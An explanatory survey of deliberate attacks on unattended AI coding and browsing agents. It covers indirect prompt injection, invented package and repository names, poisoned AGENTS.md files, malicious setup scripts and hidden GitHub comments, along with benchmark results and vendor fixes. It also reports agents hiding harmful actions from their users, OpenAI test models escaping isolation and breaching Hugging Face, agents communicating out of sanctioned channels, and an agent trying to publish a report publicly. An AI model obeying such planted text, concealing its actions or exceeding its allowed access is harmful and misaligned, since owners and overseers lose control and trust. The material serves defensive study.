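# Deliberate attacks on unattended AI agents and agent swarms

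## What unattended agents are, and how an attack differs from an accident

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, calling tools such as a shell, a web browser or an email account, until it has finished a task. Before acting, many agents show a person an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse the next command. An unattended agent, also called a background agent, skips this step, so its actions take effect before anyone has looked at them. An agent swarm is a group of many agents that one owner runs at the same time, whether or not its members communicate. People set agents up this way because it saves them hours of watching. But it also lets an outsider who wants a file from the owner's computer get an agent already working there to send it, instead of having to break in.

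### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

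A model's context is everything it receives at a given step. In Codex, each item in the context has a role that marks how much weight the model should give it. But the output of a command sits in the same running list as the owner's request, and the model's next step depends on the whole list. If the command printed a web page or a stranger's bug report, that text is now in the context too. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else.

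A model can delete a file only through the program around it, which has whatever rights the owner has given it. For cloud tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, three choices determine what a run can access: which code repositories the owner selects, what network access and stored values the environment has, and which connectors (links to services such as Slack) the owner includes. Anthropic includes all of the owner's connectors by default, and a run can write to those services as well as read from them. The agent's actions there appear under the owner's name, so code changes carry the owner's user name on the code-hosting site GitHub, and chat messages come from the owner's account. A colleague who receives such a message cannot tell from the account whether it was written by the owner, the agent, or a hijacked agent, meaning one that carries out an attacker's instructions with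 its owner's permissions.

The limits on an agent don't cover all its tools equally. Codex confines its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands. It does not confine tools that come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Bolin writes that those servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

### Three ways of running without review

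An event can start an agent. Anthropic's documentation describes a review that begins whenever someone opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and an investigation that begins when a monitoring system raises an alert. Whoever causes the event chooses when the agent starts and often supplies the first text it reads. On a public project, that person may be a stranger, as in the attack on the agent that handled incoming issues for Cline, a coding tool.

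An agent can also run on a schedule. In another of Anthropic's examples, a task runs every weeknight, reads the issues opened since the last run, labels and assigns them, and posts a summary for the team in the morning. An outsider can't control when this agent runs, but can leave text where the agent will look and wait for it to run. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) announced both kinds of trigger in April and advertised that routines don't depend on the owner's laptop being open.

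The remaining way is a parallel launch, in which a person or an orchestrator starts several agents at once. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents and collects their results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that Anthropic assigned to one AI safety research problem in April 2026. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on a common forum, for a total of 800 hours of work. A parallel launch doesn't need an outside event to trigger it, but nobody reads 800 hours of agent activity as it happens. The three ways can also occur together, as when two updates to the same pull request start two independent Claude Code sessions.

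Much of this work ends in something a person reads, such as a draft change to the code. That review covers only the finished product, and by then the commands the agent ran while producing it have already taken effect.

Public figures on how common unattended agents are come largely from one vendor and largely from programming, so they indicate a direction more than a total. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Users who do see the prompts approve 97% of them. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on the individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen another default. In this mode a classifier, a second model that sorts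 actions into safe and risky, does most of the approving. Such a session is unattended in the sense used here, even if someone is sitting in front of it, because most actions take effect without a person deciding on them first. Cloud runs normally begin in the same mode. Earlier in the year The Decoder reported, from another Anthropic study, that new users let about 20% of their sessions run with full automatic approval and that experienced users grant more freedom. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity has also more than doubled since late 2025.

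The largest published figure for swarms again comes from Anthropic. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitoring program screened every action before it ran, making over a billion decisions that month, and blocked about one in 47,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a separate system checks transcripts afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to humans. Anthropic is not a typical owner of agents, because it also builds them, but these figures give a fair idea of how little of a swarm's work a person can see.

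### Accident and attack

In an accident, the agent harms its owner through its own error or conduct, whereas in an attack someone else chooses the harm and arranges the input that causes it. In *Takedown*, a security analysis of eight coding agents, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between accidental misbehaviour and exploitation by an adversary, and note that either can cause severe damage.

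An attack and an accident can involve the same action but differ in where the choice of harm came from. Anthropic describes a session in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude, looking for another route, tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt. Nobody had wanted the report to leak; the agent was trying to finish its job and chose a bad way to do it. Someone trying to steal the report would have wanted the same action, and a log that recorded only the command would not show whether it was an attack or an accident.

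An accident can also be very large. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 models in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion, but no outside attacker was directing the agents. OpenAI calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

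The distinction matters most for measurement. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that an agent does something harmful when it reads input *x*. An ordinary error rate is the average of *f* over the inputs that come up in the owner's work. An attacker instead looks for the input with the highest *f* among all the texts they can place in front of the agent, and an agent with a low average may still fail nearly every time on a few inputs. The attacker can also try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 63% for a hundred attempts at *p* = 1%. An attacker who sees some attempts fail can adjust the next one, which may raise *p*.

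The figure of one blocked decision in 47,000 comes from agents doing their assigned work, so it is very weak evidence of how the same agents would handle planted text. Nor does a failure rate measured under attack show how often a system fails in ordinary use. After a red-teaming exercise, in which testers play the attacker, Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, and warned that this is not the miss rate on real traffic. The testers had built the set to find the places where the classifier fails.

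### A borderline case: invented package names

Language models sometimes produce the name of a software package that does not exist. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* describes a test in which an agent generated a complete web application, the code crashed, and the agent recommended installing a missing component called starlette-reverse-proxy. The installation failed because the public Python registry held no such package. This was an accident, and it did little harm. Trend Micro points out that if an attacker had already published malicious code under that name, the same step could have given the attacker control of the whole system.

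The agent makes the same error in both versions. By the definition above, it is an attack if somebody has registered a malicious package for the agent to find, because a person chose the harm and arranged the input, even though the model made the error unprompted. The attacker needs little luck, because these errors are predictable.

The security company Aikido found agents trying to use a package called react-codeshift from npm, the main JavaScript registry. The name was apparently a blend of two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and nobody had planted it. Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen registered it in January 2026, before an attacker could.

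Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how predictable such names are for agent skills in *Skills That Don't Exist*. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. They sent 15,000 requests for skill recommendations to 12 configurations of models and agents and checked each returned name against the live registries and GitHub. On average, 36.9% of the distinct names that agents recommended did not exist. This average is a poor guide to the risk because it counts each name once, however often an agent invented it, and an attacker cares about the names that recur. An agent with a low average that keeps inventing the same names is therefore a better target than one whose invented names vary. In repeated runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned its most frequent invented name 7.8 times in 10. Most invented names appeared in only one configuration's answers,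 but 410 appeared in the answers of two or more, and those 410 accounted for 15.3% of all invented recommendations.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a complete attack. A user typically asks a coding agent to copy a repository by its project name alone, and the agent must fill in the owner's name to complete the address. Models got the owner wrong for 92% of the recently popular repositories in the study. The researchers queried models to find the most common wrong addresses, registered suitable ones and placed instructions there. The coding assistant Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fetched the planted repository in 7 of 20 runs and followed the instructions in 5 of those 7, for an overall attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) of 25%. Windsurf, another assistant, fetched the planted repository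 in all 20 runs and followed the instructions in 13. The samples are small, and the researchers chose names that worked, as an attacker would, so the percentages do not measure the risk to an average user. The model would get addresses wrong even without an attacker, but the agent finds instructions to follow at the wrong address only because someone put them there.

### Where attackers stand and what they want

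The attacker in that study is about as weak as an attacker can be. Spira and colleagues assume only that this person can register a new project and see which existing ones are popular, which the platforms publish. Anyone who can write public content is in this position. Getting there requires very little, since Yuan and colleagues note that the skill registry ClawHub accepts accounts that are a week old, but the attacker cannot choose who will come across the content.

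An attacker who can message an agent can choose whose agent to attack. An email, calendar invitation or shared document reaches a particular owner's agent, and so does a pull request on a project where pull requests start the agent.

An attacker who controls a tool is in an even stronger position. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious MCP server that looks to the agent like any legitimate provider but hides instructions in its tool descriptions. Agent programs such as Codex put tool descriptions into the prompt at the start, so the attacker's text is in the context before the agent reads any documents. An attacker who controls another agent can exploit the trust between agents that work together, and Chu warns that one compromised agent could bring down a whole orchestrated group.

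Lastly, an attacker may already hold credentials, and what they can do depends on which ones. The token for starting a Claude Code task from another program lets its holder trigger only that task and attach text to it. Anthropic labels the text as untrusted data and tells the model to ignore any instructions in it unless the owner has written otherwise in the saved prompt. An attacker with the owner's full login could rewrite the saved prompt.

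These positions are not fixed. Lee and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can alter files in the agent's workspace from one who is outside the machine, but they observe that a project may include a third party's module, and with it the third party's files. The workspace then contains text from a stranger who never had access to it.

Theft and code execution are the attack aims with the most evidence behind them. Lee and colleagues examined eight agents and were able to run arbitrary commands through five and steal data from anywhere on the machine through four, in each case without the user's approval. These were 2025 products, and the vendors have had time to fix them. Spira and colleagues consider code execution the most attractive aim for an attacker who works at scale, because the attacker can use each compromised machine to run ransomware, mine cryptocurrency or flood other sites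 with traffic. Sabotage requires only permission to delete or overwrite data, which coding agents usually have.

An attacker may also run up the owner's bills. Cryptocurrency mining does this through electricity and computing charges. A more direct way is to trigger agent runs, for example with a flood of pull requests. Claude Code's cloud tasks count against the owner's subscription allowance and, if the owner has turned on usage credits, continue at metered prices once the allowance is gone. Hourly caps limit how fast the pull requests could use up the allowance.

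Influencing an agent's advice is the least noticeable of the aims. In one task that Anthropic suggests, an agent scans the error logs after a software release and posts a "go" or "no-go" for the team. False entries in those logs could turn a no-go into a go, even though the agent would only have read, summarised and posted, as its owner asked. Chu describes a slower version, in which an agent retrieves a document during a routine search. The document corrupts the agent's persistent memory (the notes it saves and rereads in later sessions) and affects its work on an unrelated task weeks later. A monitor that looks for dangerous commands would find none in either case.

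## How text an agent reads becomes an instruction it follows

An indirect prompt injection reaches an agent the same way a false log entry does, through a tool that fetches text, but it gives the agent something new to do rather than misleading it about the facts. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of this attack. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves documents for a model, people with no access to the application can write part of the model's input.

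The researchers tried the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page changed the model's behaviour even when the user could not see them. The researchers took a list of harms to look for from ordinary computer security, including data theft, fraud, malware and doctored summaries. They also noticed that an attacker might not have to spell out every step, because a model given only a goal could work out some of the searches and persuasion itself. They demonstrated these attacks on early systems and did not measure how often they work.

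### How injection differs from jailbreaking

Prompt injection and jailbreaking both use text to make a model do what it otherwise would not, and people often confuse them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates them by who writes the text and whose rules it breaks. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get around the model's refusal training to get harmful help. In a direct prompt injection, a user tries to override the instructions of the company or developer behind the application, such as by making a shop's assistant grant a discount. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party writes the text, and the user has done nothing wrong.

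Refusal training is a poor defence against indirect injection because the requested action doesn't have to look harmful. Marking an email as read is routine when the owner requests it, but it is an attack when a stranger requests it to make the owner miss a contract deadline. The model can only tell these cases apart by working out who made the request.

### From a web page to a tool call

Suppose an owner asks an unattended agent to look up a museum's opening hours and put a Saturday visit in her calendar. The agent has one tool that fetches web pages and another that creates calendar entries. Somebody has added a sentence to the museum's page asking AI assistants to also create a Sunday entry titled "Buy blue socks".

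The model first calls the tool that fetches the museum's page, and the agent program adds the page's text to the context. The context now holds two requests about calendar entries, one from the owner and one from a stranger. If the model treats both as part of the job, it returns two calendar calls. The program confirms that each call names a real tool and fills in the right fields, and the calendar service confirms that the agent is allowed to create entries. The Sunday entry appears, and the agent reports that it has booked the museum visit.

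Everything here worked as its designers intended except the model's choice at one step. The program had no basis for rejecting the Sunday call, because a tool call does not record which sentence led to it. If the page had contained a request for a copy of the owner's documents and the agent had had an email tool, the same steps would have resulted in theft.

### No boundary between instructions and data

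A language model assigns a probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it, written *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ). Those earlier tokens include the developer's instructions, the owner's request, the museum's page, and the role labels that programs such as Codex attach to each item. Training a model to take these labels into account makes it less likely to follow an instruction written by a stranger, but does not make this impossible, because the labels are also input to the same calculation.

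Security engineers often compare the problem to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor who types SQL into the name field can get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value even if it looks like a command.

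The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two attacks leads people to expect a similar fix. A parameterised query enforces a database's distinction between instructions and data, but a model has no such distinction to enforce. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, mark which passages are data, or scan for injections, but each method tries to add a distinction that the model lacks. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

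David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and he fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL but few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches for safer defaults to spread. The missing boundary between instructions and data means nobody can promise that a model will never follow a stranger's instruction, but we can't infer from that how often a well-trained model will do so.

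### The confused deputy

He would rather call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. For example, an office print server that can open every employee's files might print the payroll for an employee who has no right to read it. The simple fix is for the server to check whether the person asking has the right to see a file before opening it.

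An agent cannot reliably make that check because the owner's request and the stranger's request arrive in the same text. In the museum example, the stranger had no access to the calendar but didn't need it, because the agent did. David C therefore tells designers to assess an injection as if the attacker could directly use every tool the agent can call. Limiting the agent's permissions reduces what that attacker could do, even if the model remains just as easy to confuse.

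### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports success rates from a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation advised on them and on the scoring. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

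Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used agents that call tools for jobs such as shopping, healthcare and finance, 15 used coding agents, and 8 used computer-use agents, which operate a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario put the agent partway through an ordinary task and let the attacker insert text in one place, such as an email, a product review or a code comment. The harmful action was always close to the task. For example, the attacker tried to get an agent sorting email to mark an important message as read, and an agent fixing a bug to insert a backdoor (a hidden way in).

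The agent also had to conceal what it had done. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. A successful injection makes it post a one-star review and tell the user that the five-star review has been posted. Dziemian and colleagues included this condition because users tend to read only an agent's final message, and logs of its tool calls are too long for most people to inspect. An owner who comes back to an unattended agent is likely to do the same. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model graded the final message for signs of the attack. Two scenarios used only the grader, and seven used only the program, so those seven did not test for concealment.

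Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate at 8.5%, followed by Kimi K2 at 4.8%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest, at 0.5%. These rates understate how often attackers took control, because they exclude cases where the model took the harmful action but its final message revealed the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its final message showed no sign of the attack.

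The models look less secure when one counts scenarios instead of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues excluded a four-scenario pilot from their results. In the remaining 37 scenarios, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every one and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. For every model, successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace as attempts went on, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

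Tool-calling agents were hijacked most often, in 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for computer-use agents and 2.51% for coding agents. The coding scenarios were based on transcripts of real coding sessions. The researchers suspect that these scenarios more closely resembled the models' safety training, which may partly explain the lower rate.

To test whether attacks on one model work on others, the researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. Of these, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on would therefore do best to develop the attack against the most resistant model. One template, which told the agent it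 was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small wording changes.

The conditions favoured the attackers in several ways. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact action they had to cause, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally surround a model. In one respect, the conditions were harder than real life. The attacker had one piece of text and the agent had one turn, which could include several tool calls, so attackers couldn't adapt to the agent's response or build up an attack over a long session. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks but don't extend that claim to attacks over many turns.

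### GPT-Red, an automated attacker

Recruiting people to attack models is slow and yields too few examples to train on. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model built to do the attacking. It learned by self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. In each practice scenario, GPT-Red controlled text such as part of a file or the body of an email, and earned a reward if its injection worked. The defending models earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so they could not win by refusing all work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on it as on some of its largest post-training runs, and does not release it.

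OpenAI then built its own copy of the Gray Swan scenarios, which GPT-Red had not trained on, and compared GPT-Red with human testers in attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Some of this gap may reflect effort rather than skill, because more attempts break more scenarios. The 13% is the more worrying number for anyone who relies on safety figures, because the human result alone would have made GPT-5.1 look fairly robust when it was vulnerable in most of the scenarios.

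GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine that Andon Labs had supplied for OpenAI's office, with an AI agent in charge of prices and orders. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could watch the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. This is better evidence about real deployments than the arena result because the attacker had incomplete knowledge of the agent, although most outsiders would not have a copy to practise on. In a separate test of ten data-theft scenarios against a Codex agent running GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than an ordinary GPT-5.5 instructed to attack.

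OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one model in that family, fails six times less often on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark than the company's best production model from four months earlier. That claim concerns users who try to override a developer, so it is only indirect evidence about text from strangers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks but 3.77% of the indirect ones, or about 75 times as often.

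Only OpenAI has measured any of this. It chose the scenarios, ran the human comparison on its own copy of the arena, and scored GPT-5.6 against an attacker whose output had been used to train GPT-5.6. Keeping GPT-Red private is sensible because it is very good at breaking agents, but it prevents anyone else from repeating the tests.

### The latest system cards

In September 2026, OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, the model scored 99.79% for resistance to indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan also tested Astra, with safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Gray Swan's result is better evidence than OpenAI's internal score because an outside firm supplied the attacks and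 ran the evaluation.

Anthropic reports lower rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% failure rate over 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and that attackers never succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, gives the single-attempt rate on the same test as 0.2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls injection resistance the model's largest gain in agent safety. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

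The difference between Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% could come from either the models or the attacks, because the two tests used different attacks. Both sets came from Gray Swan and both tests allowed 15 attempts, but Anthropic used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and OpenAI used a larger set.

Prompt injection results for the same model can vary widely between tests, as they do for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. Anthropic ran its own test of the model as a browser agent, against an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques.

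| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan competition | Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan competition | Scenarios broken at least once | 35.1% |
| Rerun of successful attacks from the competition | Attacks that succeeded | 2.5% |
| Strong-attack benchmark (The Decoder) | At least one success in 1, 10 or 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
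| Browser test (Anthropic), safeguards off | Attempts that succeeded | 8.0% |
| Browser test (Anthropic), newest safeguards on | Attempts that succeeded | 1.4% |

These figures are all correct, but they differ because the attacks and the definitions of success differed. Most of the attempts behind the 0.5% figure came from people who were still experimenting, while the rerun used only attacks that had already beaten some model. The strong-attack benchmark used material chosen to be difficult. The competition also generally required an attack to be concealed to count as a success.

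The success rate for a single attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for many. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 38% of the time and a hundred more than 99% of the time. The measured values were 33.6% and 63%. Averaging over scenarios produces this pattern when attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. In that case, the average matters less to an agent's owner than which kind of scenario their agent resembles.

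How often attacks succeed also depends on the kind of tool the agent uses. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without any safeguards. In a graphical interface, with extended thinking on (the model writes out its reasoning before acting), a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced that only to 57.1%. They helped far more with the later Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, lowering the success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat.

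Journalists often ignore these differences when they compare models. The Decoder described GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate of about 3.8% as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.5. But Sol's figure comes from GPT-Red's attacks in OpenAI's environments, and no one has published a test of Opus 4.5 under those conditions.

### Will better models end the problem?

There is more reason for optimism than there was a year ago. OpenAI's measured failure rate for indirect injections fell by a factor of about 18 from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Of the competition's successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI also says that robustness training left GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities intact, which addresses the worry that a model becomes safe only by doing less. If this continues, injection might become too rare to matter.

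However, models need specific training to resist injection, not just greater capability. Across the 13 models in the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between higher scores on a hard science test and lower attack success rates (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3), which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Evidence on extended thinking is also mixed. It seemed to help Kimi K2 resist attacks a little, but Opus 4.8 with safeguards did slightly better without it in the browser test.

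Some of the improvement also comes from the software around the model. Opus 4.8 went from 31.5% to 0.5% with no change to the model. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 include safeguards unless its system card says otherwise, so the zero in 129 browser scenarios probably reflects the whole product more than the model alone. Someone who runs the same model in a homemade agent may not get the same result.

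Even a true zero failure rate would show only that the agent resisted the particular attackers it was tested against. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents meet, finding no failures would still be compatible with about 2% of such scenarios being vulnerable, and attackers do not pick scenarios at random. GPT-5.1's results are a better warning, since people had broken 13% of scenarios before a stronger attacker broke 84%. Astra's 99.79% was measured against the kind of automated attacker OpenAI used to train it. OpenAI says it kept finding new threats that break existing models as it scaled up the training.

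A low failure rate also protects agents less when an attacker can make many attempts. At a failure rate of 0.21%, about one attack in 480 succeeds, and a person who can post text in public can make that many attempts against different agents at almost no cost. Failures may cluster in a few scenarios, in which case most owners are safer than the average suggests and a few are much less safe.

No security measure is perfect, and people fall for fraudulent emails too, so a failure rate like Astra's may be acceptable for many tasks. Some risk will remain, though, and David C's position is that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate it. One hijacking in several hundred attempts is tolerable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but probably not for one that can move money.

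## Where attackers can put text that background agents will read

An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts still has to get the text in front of an agent. The places where this is possible differ in who can write there and whether the agent's owner would ever see the text. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, contrast two such places on GitHub. A project's maintainers write its README, the file that introduces the project, so an attacker must control a project to use one, and the victims are visitors whose agents read it. Anyone with an account can write an issue, and a malicious one harms the project because its maintainers' agents read issues.

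The owner may also not see all the text the agent receives. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments in an issue, for example, but most agents receive the raw text, which includes them. Web pages and emails can hide text in similar ways.

| Channel | Who can write there | What makes an agent read it | Would the owner see the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files, including instruction files for agents | Maintainers, and the suppliers of any code the project installs | Opening or building the project | Only by opening the files |
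| Issues, pull requests and comments | Usually anyone with an account | Often the posting itself | Yes, except for hidden comments |
| Web pages | Anyone, on their own site | A search or a link | Rarely, because the agent visits alone |
| Email and shared documents | Anyone who knows the address or can share a file | A request to summarise or sort | Only the visible part, if they open it |
| Tool descriptions and results | Whoever runs the tool, and whoever wrote the content it fetches | Connecting the tool, then each call | Rarely |
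| Agent skills and plugins | Anyone the marketplace accepts | Installing the package, then loading it for a task | Only by reading the package |

Agents also read their own saved notes and messages from other agents. An attacker without direct access to these can often get text into them through one of the channels in the table.

### Files in a project

A coding agent reads a project's files before it changes anything, and some of those files are meant to instruct it. An AGENTS.md file, for example, holds a project's conventions and standing instructions, and Codex treats it as trusted context. Anyone who can edit that file can direct the agent's work on later tasks.

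NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's red team took control of an AGENTS.md file through a dependency, which is outside code that a project installs. The team wrote a malicious library and a small program that used it, then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library ran, detected that it was inside Codex and wrote a new AGENTS.md file with instructions to ignore the user's request, add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of any report. Codex followed the instructions. It also put a comment in the code asking any model that summarised the change not to mention the delay, and the summary on the pull request left it out. Anyone who opened the changed file would have seen the delay and the old greeting, but someone who read only the summary would have thought the job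 was done.

The attacker in this test already had code running on the machine, so the library could have tampered with the program directly. OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that the attack does not significantly raise the risk that a malicious dependency already poses, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. The attacker still gains an agent that can fit the sabotage to whatever code it finds and write a plausible description of it.

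*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), written for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, describes an attack that needs less access. A developer asks Claude Code to get a project running, and all the project's files look harmless. The agent installed the software, tried to use it, got an error message that the project needed a setup step first, and ran that step. The setup script fetched a value from an internet record that the attacker controlled and ran it as a command, which gave the attacker a live shell on the developer's machine and access to the developer's keys. Hall and Engelbrecht don't report a success rate or a fix.

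This is barely a prompt injection, because running a setup step is part of getting a project to work, and so the project's text didn't conflict with the owner's request. Training a model to resist strangers' instructions therefore does little to prevent the attack, and a human developer who followed the same documentation would also have given the attacker access. The attacker only has to bring developers or their agents to the project. Hall and Engelbrecht suggest putting a link in a job posting or a tutorial. The wrong addresses that Spira and colleagues registered would bring them there without a link.

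### Issues, pull requests and comments

Agents that start when someone opens an issue or pull request often run in GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs. A job may have tokens that let it change the project's code.

The security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, attacked three such agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the method, which Guan calls "Comment and Control". The researchers used the title of a pull request to make Anthropic's security review agent run commands, extract credentials and publish them as a security finding or in the job's log. They used issue comments to extract an API key from Google's Gemini agent, and a hidden comment in an issue to attack GitHub's Copilot agent. The stolen credentials were exposed through GitHub itself, so the attacker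 needed no server to receive them. The attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents began automatically, but the Copilot attack required someone on the project to assign the issue to Copilot.

All three companies confirmed the findings, but their fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid a $100 bounty and removed one tool from the agent. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's standing instructions. GitHub paid $500 and classified the issue as a known limitation of the design. Guan thinks the underlying problem remains because the agents still read strangers' text in the same place where they hold powerful tools and secrets. He believes the method would still work against Anthropic's agent, but he did not attempt a full attack after the fix.

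Novee Security reported similar results in August 2026 after examining agents running in the vendors' own GitHub projects, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. A GitHub issue led Claude Code to execute the attacker's code, which could then read files and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic issued several patches and registered the flaw as CVE-2026-54316. The vendors had shipped similar default settings to customers, so other organisations could have the same weakness without making any mistake themselves.

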